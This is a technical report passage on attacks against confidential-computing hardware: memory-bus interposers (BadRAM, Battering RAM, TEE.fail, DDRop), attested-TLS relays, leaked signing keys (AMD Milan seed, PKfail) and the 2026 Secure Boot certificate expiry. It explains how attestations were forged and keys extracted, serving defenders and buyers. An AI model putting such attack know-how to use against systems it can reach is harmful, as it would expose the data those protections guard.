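Asad and colleagues explain that confidential computing is designed to trust only the processor chip and to assume that an attacker may control everything outside it. That includes the memory modules, which on most servers plug into slots so that technicians can add or replace them. Someone who removes a module can insert an interposer between it and its slot. An interposer is a small circuit board that monitors or alters the signals between two components.

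The processor encrypts data before they leave the silicon. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the attacks of 2025 to one property of this encryption. It is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext while the key stays the same:

$$C = E_K(P, a)$$

Here *P* is a block of data, *a* is its physical address, *K* is the key and *C* is the ciphertext that travels to memory. An observer can't decrypt *C* but can notice when it repeats. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in one block and the observer can guess the answer once, they can work out every later answer at that address from its ciphertext.

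The formula also has no term for time, so if an attacker keeps an old *C* in place, it decrypts correctly to the old data, and the processor can't detect that a newer version should be there. Engineers call the missing guarantee freshness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such a memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

A counter *n* that goes up with every write would solve both problems, provided that the processor also stores a check value that depends on it:

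$$C = E_K(P, a, n)$$

The difficulty is storing *n* for every block. One terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and at 8 bytes each their counters would fill 128 gigabytes. The processor can't hold that much, so the counters have to go into the same untrusted memory. There they need counters of their own, and so on up to a single value inside the processor. If each counter at one level covers eight at the level below, a full check takes 8 levels for 512 megabytes of protected memory and 12 levels for a terabyte. Caching would avoid many of these checks, but the scheme would still take considerable time and memory.

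Intel's original SGX, the version for PCs, changed the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped this to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large AI models need the higher limit, so the weakness comes from the same change that made confidential computing practical for them.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin got around the delays that limit PIN guesses on a personal computer's encrypted drive. After 32 wrong PINs, the computer normally allows one attempt every ten minutes, so trying a million six-digit PINs would take 19 years. Some AMD machines store the count of wrong attempts, encrypted, in a separate chip, and restoring an earlier copy of the chip's contents also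 restores the earlier count. The researchers cut the time to 20 days. The attack matters for small AI devices in shops or clinics, which a thief can carry away.

### Four experiments on server memory

BadRAM, a 2024 attack, needed about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Each memory module contains a small chip that reports the module's size at start-up. Researchers made this chip report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. Software could then reach protected memory through the address that the processor didn't guard. Wilke's doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck describes how this let an attacker forge attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP.

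AMD responded with firmware that looks for such double addresses at start-up and records in the attestation that the check took place. This only helps if the verifier requires the record.

In 2025 a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham got past such checks with Battering RAM, an attack using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The interposer behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting addresses later. The attack gave access to memory that SGX and SEV-SNP protect, but it worked only on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory. Red Hot Cyber reports that the team disclosed the attack to Intel in January 2025 and to AMD in February, and that Arm, which designs a similar technology, also replied that its guarantees don't cover physical access.

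TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and extended the problem to the newer DDR5 memory. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the industry's name for the isolated area.) Chuang and colleagues built an interposer from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. Their device only read data without altering it, and they also needed control of the server's operating system to route the relevant data through the interposer.

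They used it to watch the Intel program that certifies each machine's attestations. To make a signature, the program looks up values in a small table in encrypted memory, and the repeated ciphertexts revealed which entries it was using. One signature was enough to calculate the machine's key. The server had Intel's best status, "UpToDate", so even a strict verifier would have accepted it.

With that key, the team could sign a false Intel attestation on any computer, even one with no protection running. The harm a stolen key can do across a fleet depends on how quickly verifiers stop accepting it. AMD's newest processors were vulnerable in a different way. They hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor, which Asad and colleagues describe as closing the ciphertext side channel, but this does not stop someone from reading the ciphertexts off the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing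 keys from a widely used encryption library inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

The attack put AI customers at risk indirectly, without breaking the GPU's own key. Software in the virtual machine ties the processor's attestation to the GPU's. Once the team could fake the processor's attestation, they controlled that software and could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. One of the applications they fooled was a front end for a language model, whose users would have seen a valid check for both chips while their prompts went to unprotected hardware.

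DDRop, published in September 2026, changes memory instead of reading it. Its interposer drops chosen writes undetected, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding design work and assembly. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to read its traffic, which somebody might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device, and can do the rest remotely. The team has published its designs and code, so other attackers don't have to repeat the design work.

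On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the missing writes to gain access to the protected records that describe each virtual machine. They switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, and its attestation looked no different. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They also replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, so that software with a back door passed attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

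| Experiment | Reported cost | What it achieved | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | Access to protected memory, forged attestations | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Stolen keys, forged Intel attestations | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
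| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Altered memory, forged TDX attestations | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

The costs exclude the researchers' time and the servers they practised on. The skill needed is also hard to put a price on, though less is needed each time a team publishes working designs. All four experiments took place on machines the researchers controlled, and there is no public report of a criminal or a state using one of these attacks. A customer would be unlikely to notice one, because TEE.fail only involves observing memory traffic and DDRop lets the attacker restore the original data.

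The experiments also depended on plug-in memory. An H100's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. But the Shenzhen workshops replace such memory commercially, so it can still be reached.

### Who is responsible for the building?

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings but say that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel has said since 2021 that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the public number that identifies a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company's position is the same for the later attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments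 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

Treating physical attacks separately from remote ones is reasonable. A remote hacker, another customer on the same machine or an administrator working from home can't fit a circuit board under a memory module. An attacker needs both control of the server's software and physical access to the server, and guards, cameras and locked cages can limit who has both.

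De Meulemeester and colleagues object that the vendors promise more than this, because confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. The provider's own technician could fit the device, as could a contractor or the police with a court order. Guards hired by the provider don't protect customers if the provider itself allows the tampering.

There is also dispute over how clearly vendors disclose that they exclude physical attacks. Google's security review of TDX lists only software threats, including the hypervisor, the operating system and the start-up firmware. A specialist would understand that physical attacks are excluded, but a buyer might not. Wombatech (2025) reports that none of the chip makers gives the exclusions much prominence, and that many companies using the technology make wrong or misleading public claims about it. It also reports that the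 chip makers promote the technology for small servers in remote locations, where physical access is a top threat.

Some systems run on machines outside any guarded building. Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation. All members of one such network, Secret Network, share a single master key, and reading one member's protected memory was enough to obtain it. The network's currency had a market value of $57 million. The attacker can be the machine's owner, working undisturbed at home, and an attack costing under $1,000 could yield far more than it costs.

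The two sides disagree less about the technology than about what customers may expect from it. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud firm can accept the vendors' position if it mainly fears hackers and careless staff, but not if it has to keep records from a government that can compel the cloud firm. Excluding physical tampering is worst for a regulator that wants chips to report on their owner.

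### Attested connections that end at another machine

A customer who relies on a building's physical security also needs to know that the machine they are connected to is inside that building. Attestation can verify what the machine is and what software it runs, but not where it is.

Web browsers connect to servers through the TLS protocol, in which a certificate proves the server's name. Attested TLS adds evidence from the hardware. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two versions, one from Intel and one proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Both send this evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the user's program learns that some genuine machine is running the expected software, but not which machine.

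An attacker on the network can exploit this by diverting the connection to a different server with the same software. Sardar (2025) notes that the other server may be in the same data centre or a different one. Diversion alone may do little harm, since the second server also protects the data, but it becomes serious when that server contains an interposer. The attacker then doesn't need to get into a guarded building, because they can divert the customer's connection to a compromised server outside it.

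In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the user and an honest server, so the user's program checks the server's evidence but encrypts its data to the attacker. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), summarising a report in The Register, says that researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and that none prevented a relay. The flaw is rated high severity and affects products including Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

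Specialists disagree about how serious this flaw is. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of building the connection, not the hardware or attestation. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Sakurai's analysis partly supports the argument. If the report contains a hash of the server's certificate or key, as in the earlier step-by-step example, a relay works only if somebody has also stolen the matching private key. Sakurai concludes that, if the software is sound, stealing the key takes a physical attack. A design that ties the report only to a random number is weaker.

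Software can fix this flaw. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes keeping the usual server name check and tying the attestation to the current connection's key exchange. Both checks are necessary because a valid name and a valid attestation don't protect the customer if they belong to different machines. The IETF was still comparing designs in September 2026, so customers can't yet ask for a standard one.

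### Defences and their upkeep

| Defence | What it helps against | New silicon needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and seals | Parts added in transit or during repair | No |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Anyone opening the device | No, but a new enclosure |
| Operator's list of known machines | Machines outside the operator's control | No |
| Start-up memory check | BadRAM | No, a firmware update |
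| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | Battering RAM, part of DDRop | Not on fifth-generation Xeon or Xeon 6 with P-cores |
| Encryption that changes with every write, plus freshness | All four experiments, in principle | Yes |

A buyer can inspect a server on arrival by comparing it with the maker's photographs and parts list. Someone who takes out the memory modules should be able to see an interposer, but a module that reports a false size, as in BadRAM, would look normal. In a shortage, when owners fit memory from resellers or older machines, the modules deserve as much suspicion as the server.

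Inspectors can find an interposer only while it is installed. If they open each server once every 30 days and an attacker leaves the interposer in for 3 days, the inspectors have about a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance is lower for TEE.fail, because the attacker needs the interposer only until they have extracted the key, which still works after the interposer is removed.

Tamper-evident seals help because the evidence remains after the attacker has gone, but they don't prevent tampering, and somebody has to check them against a record. Repairs make this tedious. If an operator has 10,000 servers and technicians open 5 percent of them each year, repairs will break about ten seals a week. Staff have to match each broken seal to a repair order and fit a new one. A dishonest technician would have a repair order too, so some operators send two people to do repairs.

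A stronger option is an enclosure that detects opening and erases the secret keys. Makers of key-storage devices already use this approach, and the higher levels of the FIPS 140 standard require it. The device fails closed, which protects the secrets but takes the device out of service. Its sensors usually need a battery that lasts through shipping and storage, and a false alarm or a dead battery can also destroy the keys. Sealing an eight-GPU server this way is much harder than sealing a small box, because the server needs a lot of cooling and regular repairs.

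Apple photographs its Private Cloud Compute servers and fits them with seals and tamper switches. It also tries to limit what an attacker gains by altering one machine. Its stated goal, in a 2024 account of the system, is that an attacker shouldn't be able to target a particular user without compromising the system broadly, even after physically attacking some machines. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the part of the system that picks the servers doesn't receive the user's identity.

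If one machine in 1,000 is compromised and each request goes to a machine at random, a user who sends ten requests a day would expose three or four of their 3,650 requests in a year. The attacker would get 0.1 percent of everybody's requests and couldn't choose whose. This would be of little use to someone seeking one person's secrets, but almost every regular user would have some requests exposed.

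Apple's own servers also use chips with the memory in the processor's package, which leaves no slot for an interposer. The Google machines that Apple added in 2026 contain Intel processors and presumably ordinary memory modules, so the attacks on TDX matter more there. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust should help.

Most customers can't inspect the operator's machines, so they need the operator to vouch for them. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with ordinary certificates. Each processor has a permanent identity number, which appears in evidence signed by the chip maker. The operator reads the number when it installs a server and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the operator has certified the number in it. An attacker with a server at home has no such certificate. A stolen attestation key doesn't help either,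 because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from.

The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, and registering a machine took 6 to 7 milliseconds. The prototype also handles AMD's processors and Arm's planned equivalent, though Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed.

The ongoing work is keeping the list correct. An operator that replaces a quarter of its 10,000 servers every year has to withdraw 2,500 certificates a year. If it misses 1 percent, 25 machines a year pass to strangers with a valid endorsement, and someone could then fit an interposer to any of them. Sakurai's design lets the operator withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

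One alternative is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which work in much the same way but only for Intel's processors. AMD lets registered cloud firms use a signing key that identifies the firm. Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance keep a shared public register of machines, which they witness in person and vote to add. This takes far more work than one firm signing its own list, but outsiders don't have to rely on one firm's word. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, blockchain projects began moving to such lists and to location checks.

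As Sakurai acknowledges, all of these lists shift trust to the operator's physical security, and none of them helps if the operator is the attacker or if somebody altered the server before the operator registered it. They address the problem of a stranger's machine at home, but not the researchers' main complaint.

Only better memory protection would resolve that complaint, and Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is the closest available option. It is off by default, so buyers of TDX servers should check whether it is on. The mode stores a check value with the data, which blocks attacks like Battering RAM and stops DDRop from altering another customer's virtual machine. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had launched themselves. The check value also doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts, so it doesn't stop TEE.fail.

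Fixing the underlying weakness requires encryption that changes with every write and a processor that can recognise old data. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, and Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026. Operators will therefore have to rely on the locks, seals and lists until they replace today's servers.

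## How keys and certificates leak, get revoked and expire

Hardware safeguards depend on secret device keys, such as the one stolen in the TEE.fail attack, and on vendors' secret signing keys. Someone who copies a chip's device key can impersonate that chip, and someone with a vendor's signing key can sign firmware that every device trusting the key will run.

### Where keys come from and who can copy them

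Factory equipment can generate a chip's secret and write it into the chip, but then the operators could keep a copy, or one could remain in the equipment or a backup. It is safer for the chip to generate the secret itself and release only the matching public key for the maker to certify, though the maker still has to be sure that the key came from a genuine chip.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports, based on reverse engineering, that AMD's Milan server processors store a 32-byte root seed in fuses, tiny links that hold a value permanently once blown. AMD's certificate server can supply a certificate for any chip at any firmware version, so AMD must be able to compute the public key for that version. Three version numbers, each from 0 to 255, give about 16.8 million combinations per chip, so AMD presumably keeps the seeds, or something equivalent, and computes the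 keys on demand. If so, anyone who stole that data could impersonate every chip it covers.

A vendor should keep its signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists several cases of exposed keys. In 2023, a ransomware gang published 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI, including 27 firmware signing keys that affected 57 products. In 2025, two private keys were found in a firmware update package for Clevo laptops, and researchers found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on them. AMD processors also checked updates to their internal code with an example key that NIST had published.

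### Keys that change with the firmware

A firmware update can't fix a key leak if the chip always signs with the same device key, as AMD's first confidential processors did. The firmware version was only a field in the attestation report, so an attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, steal the key and sign a report with any version number.

AMD's answer was to derive a different key for each version. The processor starts from the root seed and applies a hash function repeatedly, counting down from version 255:

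$$S_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad S_{i-1} = H(S_i), \qquad K_v = H(0 \,\|\, S_v)$$

*K_v* is the secret that firmware version *v* receives, and the zeros in front of *S_v* keep *K_v* separate from the chain. The real scheme repeats this for three layers of firmware. Suppose version 21 repairs a flaw in version 20. Computing *S*₂₁ from the root takes 234 hashes, and computing *S*₂₀ takes one more. Only the permanent boot code can read the root seed. It computes the value for the installed version, erases the higher ones and blocks access to the seed before any other code runs.

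An attacker who breaks into version 20 of the firmware would have to reverse the hash function to compute version 21's key, which isn't feasible. A verifier that requires version 21 will therefore reject the attacker's reports, and a signature made with version 21's key proves that the chip has the repair. Newer firmware can still compute older keys, which AMD allows so that operators can go back to an earlier version.

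A different design, which the Trusted Computing Group standardised as DICE, mixes a fingerprint of the firmware itself into the key, so altered firmware gets the wrong key even if it has the right version number. Shen and Qin note that if AMD switched to this design, it could no longer attest earlier versions or ship several releases under one version number.

### One leak and a whole fleet

Many verifiers ask only whether some genuine, up-to-date chip signed the report. Such a verifier accepts a forger who holds one valid key from anywhere in the world. If each of *N* machines has a chance *p* of losing its key in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

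$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

If each of 100,000 machines has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its key, the chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63 percent. The 1 in 100,000 figure is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

| Machines the verifier accepts | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
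| 1,000 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 10,000 | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 100,000 | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99 percent | Practically certain |

The risk depends on how many machines the verifier accepts, which may be far more than the customer uses. A clinic that rents 50 well-guarded servers but accepts any valid chip of that model is at risk if any such chip is broken, including one an attacker owns. If the clinic accepts only the 50 machines on its provider's list, the yearly chance that one of them is broken falls to about 0.05 percent. To lower the chance to 1 percent for 100,000 machines, the manufacturer would have to make each one 100 times harder to break.

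Assuming that keys leak independently is also optimistic. A design flaw makes the keys in every chip of that type extractable at once, and attackers can buy one chip and practise on it.

Revocation limits how long a stolen key is useful. If leaks happen once a year on average and defenders take three months to detect and revoke each stolen key, there is a 22 percent chance at any given moment that at least one still works. The chance is 63 percent if they take a year and about 0.3 percent if they take a day. Stolen keys are hard to detect because forged attestations have valid signatures. A verifier that keeps records might detect one chip's identity in two places at once, but a verifier that checks each attestation separately cannot.

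Revoking a whole firmware version is easier, since the vendor knows which version is bad. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes a certificate-hold status for GPU firmware, which in ordinary certificate practice is a suspension that the issuer can lift. Once a version is on hold, servers still running it fail the check whether or not they are compromised, so operators have to update before the hold takes effect or lose service.

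### The seed of an AMD Milan processor

In 2026, Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed of a processor from AMD's Milan series (EPYC 7003), the first server processors to support SEV-SNP. They needed control of the server's host software and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that stores its firmware, which a server's remote-management controller can provide. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control, so AMD can't exclude this attack from its threat model as it did the interposer attacks.

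The attacker could extract the key because Milan's permanent boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. Someone who interferes with the decryption can therefore make the processor run code that AMD never signed. AMD disclosed this flaw briefly in 2021, stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number. Nobody can change the boot code, so an attacker can still reinstall the old firmware and exploit it. Because of the hash chain, however, the attacker got only the oldest version's key.

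The second mistake removed that protection. AMD blocks software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, but it didn't block software from writing to them, and an error check that would have limited such changes was switched off. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this write access to recover the seed. They could then sign an attestation for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released, while the machine ran different firmware.

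AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on later firmware. AMD told the researchers in April that it didn't think the second step required any action, because an attacker has to complete the first step before it. AMD's position is reasonable if the operator keeps the new firmware installed, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator can reinstall the old firmware.

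Revocation can do little here. AMD can't replace a seed in a chip's fuses, and updating the firmware doesn't help because the thief can compute the new version's key too. A verifier could refuse a particular chip by its identity number, but the attacker may well own the chip and has no reason to report it. Otherwise, the verifier can either refuse every Milan processor, which cuts off all of their honest users, or accept only chips on an operator's list and trust the operator. AMD lets registered cloud firms use a separate signing key, but that doesn't solve the problem on Milan because AMD uses the versioned key to protect the signing key during delivery to the chip.

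Newer AMD generations also check the firmware after decryption, and Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan. For future chips, they recommend write-protecting the seed's fuses and adding a mandatory error check.

AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors share Milan's boot code and have no versioned key. Someone who handles one of these workstations before delivery could plant firmware that gets past the computer maker's start-up check and still lets the system boot normally. AMD recommends controls that stop unauthorised changes to the flash chip. Shen and Qin suggest that buyers worried about a particular machine can also rewrite the chip with the official firmware image.

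### PKfail, a test key in finished products

The PKfail case concerns UEFI Secure Boot, the version of secure boot in most PCs and many servers. The device maker holds the top-level key, called the platform key, and uses it to decide who may hold a key exchange key (KEK). A KEK holder can change two lists in the machine's firmware storage, an allowed list of certificates whose software may start and a blocked list of software that may not.

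American Megatrends International (AMI) writes firmware that many device makers adapt. It supplied a sample platform key for testing, whose certificate name included "DO NOT TRUST", and expected each maker to replace it, but many didn't. CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordination centre, explains in *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) that the firmware only checks a key against its local store, so no automatic check stopped the test keys from reaching customers.

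One of these private keys then leaked. Binarly, a firmware security company, reported in its 2024 disclosure *PKfail* that someone who apparently worked for a contract manufacturer had published the key on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10 percent of them. The affected images covered almost 900 devices, contained 22 different untrusted keys, and dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

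Binarly also let the public upload firmware for checking. According to *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024), people had submitted 10,095 different images by September 2024, and 791 of them (7.8 percent) had an untrusted key. The affected images came from medical devices, cash machines, enterprise servers and voting machines, among others. The sample isn't random, because worried owners are probably more likely to upload firmware.

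The leaked key was in 230 of the bad images, about 29 percent. For the others, nobody has shown that the private key is public, although AMI gave its test keys to business partners and many people may have copies. Another 61 images contained a key that the firmware company Insyde generated in 2011, and some of those images belonged to devices then on sale. Phoenix, a third firmware company, told CERT/CC that all independent firmware vendors had experienced this problem at some point.

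Matrosov and Pagani reported in May 2025 that they had not found an affected device released that year. Owners of older machines can install a firmware update or use a tool that CERT/CC hosts to replace the platform key. The key sits in rewritable storage, unlike Milan's seed, so replacing it repairs the machine. But someone has to do this on each machine, and Intel, for example, said it no longer supported its listed products.

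Microsoft can't repair PKfail by adding an entry to the blocked list, because whoever holds the platform key can take control of that list. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy of the list on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, lacked entries that Microsoft's copy had. Vendors who used the Forum's copy left their devices open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

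A leak of keys for Boot Guard, an Intel safeguard that checks the firmware itself, is harder to fix. The chip's fuses store a hash that identifies the accepted key, and this hash is hard to change. The MSI leak included Boot Guard keys for 116 devices, and in 2025 Matrosov and Pagani still found devices that used leaked keys.

Device makers can limit the damage from a leaked key by using more keys. Lenovo's firmware contained 154 different platform keys and Acer's contained 6. A leaked Lenovo key would probably affect fewer models than a leaked Acer key, but Lenovo has more keys to protect and track.

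### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

The certificate for the leaked AMI key expired in November 2021, and the machines went on accepting the key. The same behaviour explains why PCs didn't stop working in 2026, when the certificates that Microsoft had issued for Secure Boot in 2011 ran out. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the dates and replacements:

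| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs | Replacement from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and blocked lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot programs, and start-up firmware on add-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
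| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The program that starts Windows | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

A machine that never received the new certificates still starts normally and installs ordinary Windows updates, because the old certificates remain on its allowed list and still match software that Microsoft signed before they expired. But Microsoft no longer signs with the expired certificates, so the machine can't receive a new Windows boot program, new entries on its blocked list or repairs for flaws in the start-up process, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026).

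The most serious loss is updates to the blocked list. BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, got past Secure Boot by using an older, flawed Windows boot program whose signature was still valid. Defenders stop such an attack by adding the old program to the list, and a machine that no longer gets updates can't block the next flawed program. Its safeguard keeps working against the threats of mid-2026 but gradually becomes less useful, so it doesn't clearly fail open or closed.

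Microsoft gave the expiry of Secure Boot certificates its own vulnerability number, according to a reposted copy of its advisory, *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*. The advisory warns that firmware defects can make the certificate update fail or behave unpredictably.

Microsoft also can't renew the certificates without the device makers, because a machine accepts a new KEK only if the holder of its platform key has signed it. Microsoft's *Understanding Secure Boot Events 1802 and 1803* (2026) describes the error that Windows records when it can't find a properly signed KEK, and lists firmware on which Windows skips the update because of known problems. If a maker has stopped supporting a model or lost track of its platform key, the owner may have no supported way to update.

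### Why servers needed manual work

Microsoft sent the new certificates to most home PCs automatically, in stages, but Windows servers don't receive them automatically. Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) told administrators to start the update themselves on any server that didn't already have the 2023 certificates. These were mostly older machines, because almost all servers released in 2025 came with the certificates. Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026) reports that the status display Microsoft added to Windows in April was off by default on servers and company-managed PCs because Microsoft assumed that administrators would track the change centrally.

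Administrators also had reason to install the new certificates slowly. Many computers lock their disk-encryption key to a measurement of the Secure Boot settings, and new certificates change that measurement. The computer then asks for a recovery key, which the owner may not have to hand. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) describes HP laptops and workstations that got stuck in recovery loops or failed to start after firmware updates in April. Similarly, a remote verifier that checks for the old measurement would reject an updated computer until somebody changed the verifier's reference values.

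The University of Wisconsin–Madison's IT department started with 20 staff machines on 12 February, moved to a group of 71 on 3 March, and moved to a wider group two weeks later, according to its page *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*.

Each virtual machine has its own copy of the certificates, so updating the physical server doesn't update the virtual machines on it. Citrix says that on some platforms, administrators can't update a virtual machine that has a virtual security chip and have to build a new one. Supermicro, which makes many AI servers, published a board-by-board list of firmware with the new certificates, but customers had to request the firmware for at least one board.

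Eclypsium, a firmware security company that sells a tool for finding outdated certificates, says that Dell issued updates for its 14th- to 16th-generation PowerEdge servers but won't for the 12th and 13th, which are out of support. Administrators can still install the certificates on those older servers through Windows. But a reset or a replacement motherboard, even years after the deadline, may bring back the factory settings, and the server may then fail to start. Eclypsium therefore advises installing the maker's firmware update first where one exists.

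Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* says the customer is ultimately responsible for the update, although the customer depends on Microsoft and the device maker to carry it out.

### Graphics cards and network cards

A graphics card has a small program, called an option ROM, that runs while the computer starts. Secure Boot also checks this program's signature, which for most cards came from the 2011 UEFI certificate. In February 2026, administrators in one of Microsoft's online question sessions worried that older Nvidia cards would fail after June. On 1 July, a Microsoft employee answered the same question on an event page (Poulsen, 2026), saying that existing cards would continue to work because the old certificate remains valid for checking firmware it has already signed.

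New card firmware needs more care. According to *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025), Microsoft returned two signed copies of each approved file between October 2025 and June 2026, one under the 2011 certificate and one under a 2023 certificate. The installer had to check which certificates the machine had and choose the right copy.

Nvidia switched its network cards to the new certificate early. NVIDIA (2025) announced that its October 2025 firmware for the ConnectX-6 Dx was the last under the old certificate and that all firmware from February 2026 would have only the new one. Secure Boot would refuse to run the updated card's start-up program on a server without the 2023 certificates. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* give the same warning for a newer card. An administrator who installs a security fix on the card before updating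 the server's certificates can therefore lose functions such as starting the server over the network. A spare card bought in 2027 may cause the same problem in an old server.

One improvement from the renewal is that add-in cards now have their own certificate, so a server can trust a graphics card's firmware without also trusting every boot program that Microsoft has signed for other companies.

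### After June

Microsoft was still installing the new Secure Boot certificates when the first old one expired in June. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that a meaningful number of devices missed that date, and that Microsoft said in its release notes of 14 July that it would continue installing the certificates in the coming months. In a support article of 29 June, Microsoft (2026) explained that the update was paused or blocked on some machines because they were waiting for firmware from their makers, or because their hardware or firmware can't take the update at all. It advised owners to leave Secure Boot on, because it still blocks known threats even when outdated.

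The last certificate expired on 19 October. Five days later, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported that computers without the 2023 certificates still started but no longer received boot patches. Windows Update itself uses a different set of certificates, which also need periodic replacement. TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) warns that machines without the current versions of these will lose their monthly updates, and so would lose protection much more quickly.

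Linux machines depend on the same certificates. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from the Linux firmware update project fwupd, warns that some machines may not have enough storage for the new entries.

### Signatures that quantum computers can't forge

The next change will be larger, because it will replace the signature algorithms as well as the keys. Milan's boot code checks firmware with RSA signatures, and the chip uses elliptic-curve signatures for its attestations. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in both systems, and vendors publish their public keys. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. Quantum computers weaken hash functions much less, so AMD could keep its chain of per-version keys but would have to replace the signatures at either end of it.

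Quantum computers are a less immediate danger to signatures than to encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted prompts now and decrypt them decades later, whereas a forged firmware signature is useful only while some device still accepts it. An accelerator scrapped after four years may never face a quantum attacker. But if designers finalize a chip's boot code in 2027, the maker sells the chip until 2031 and a hospital keeps its last machine for 15 years, the code's signature algorithm has to stay secure until 2046.

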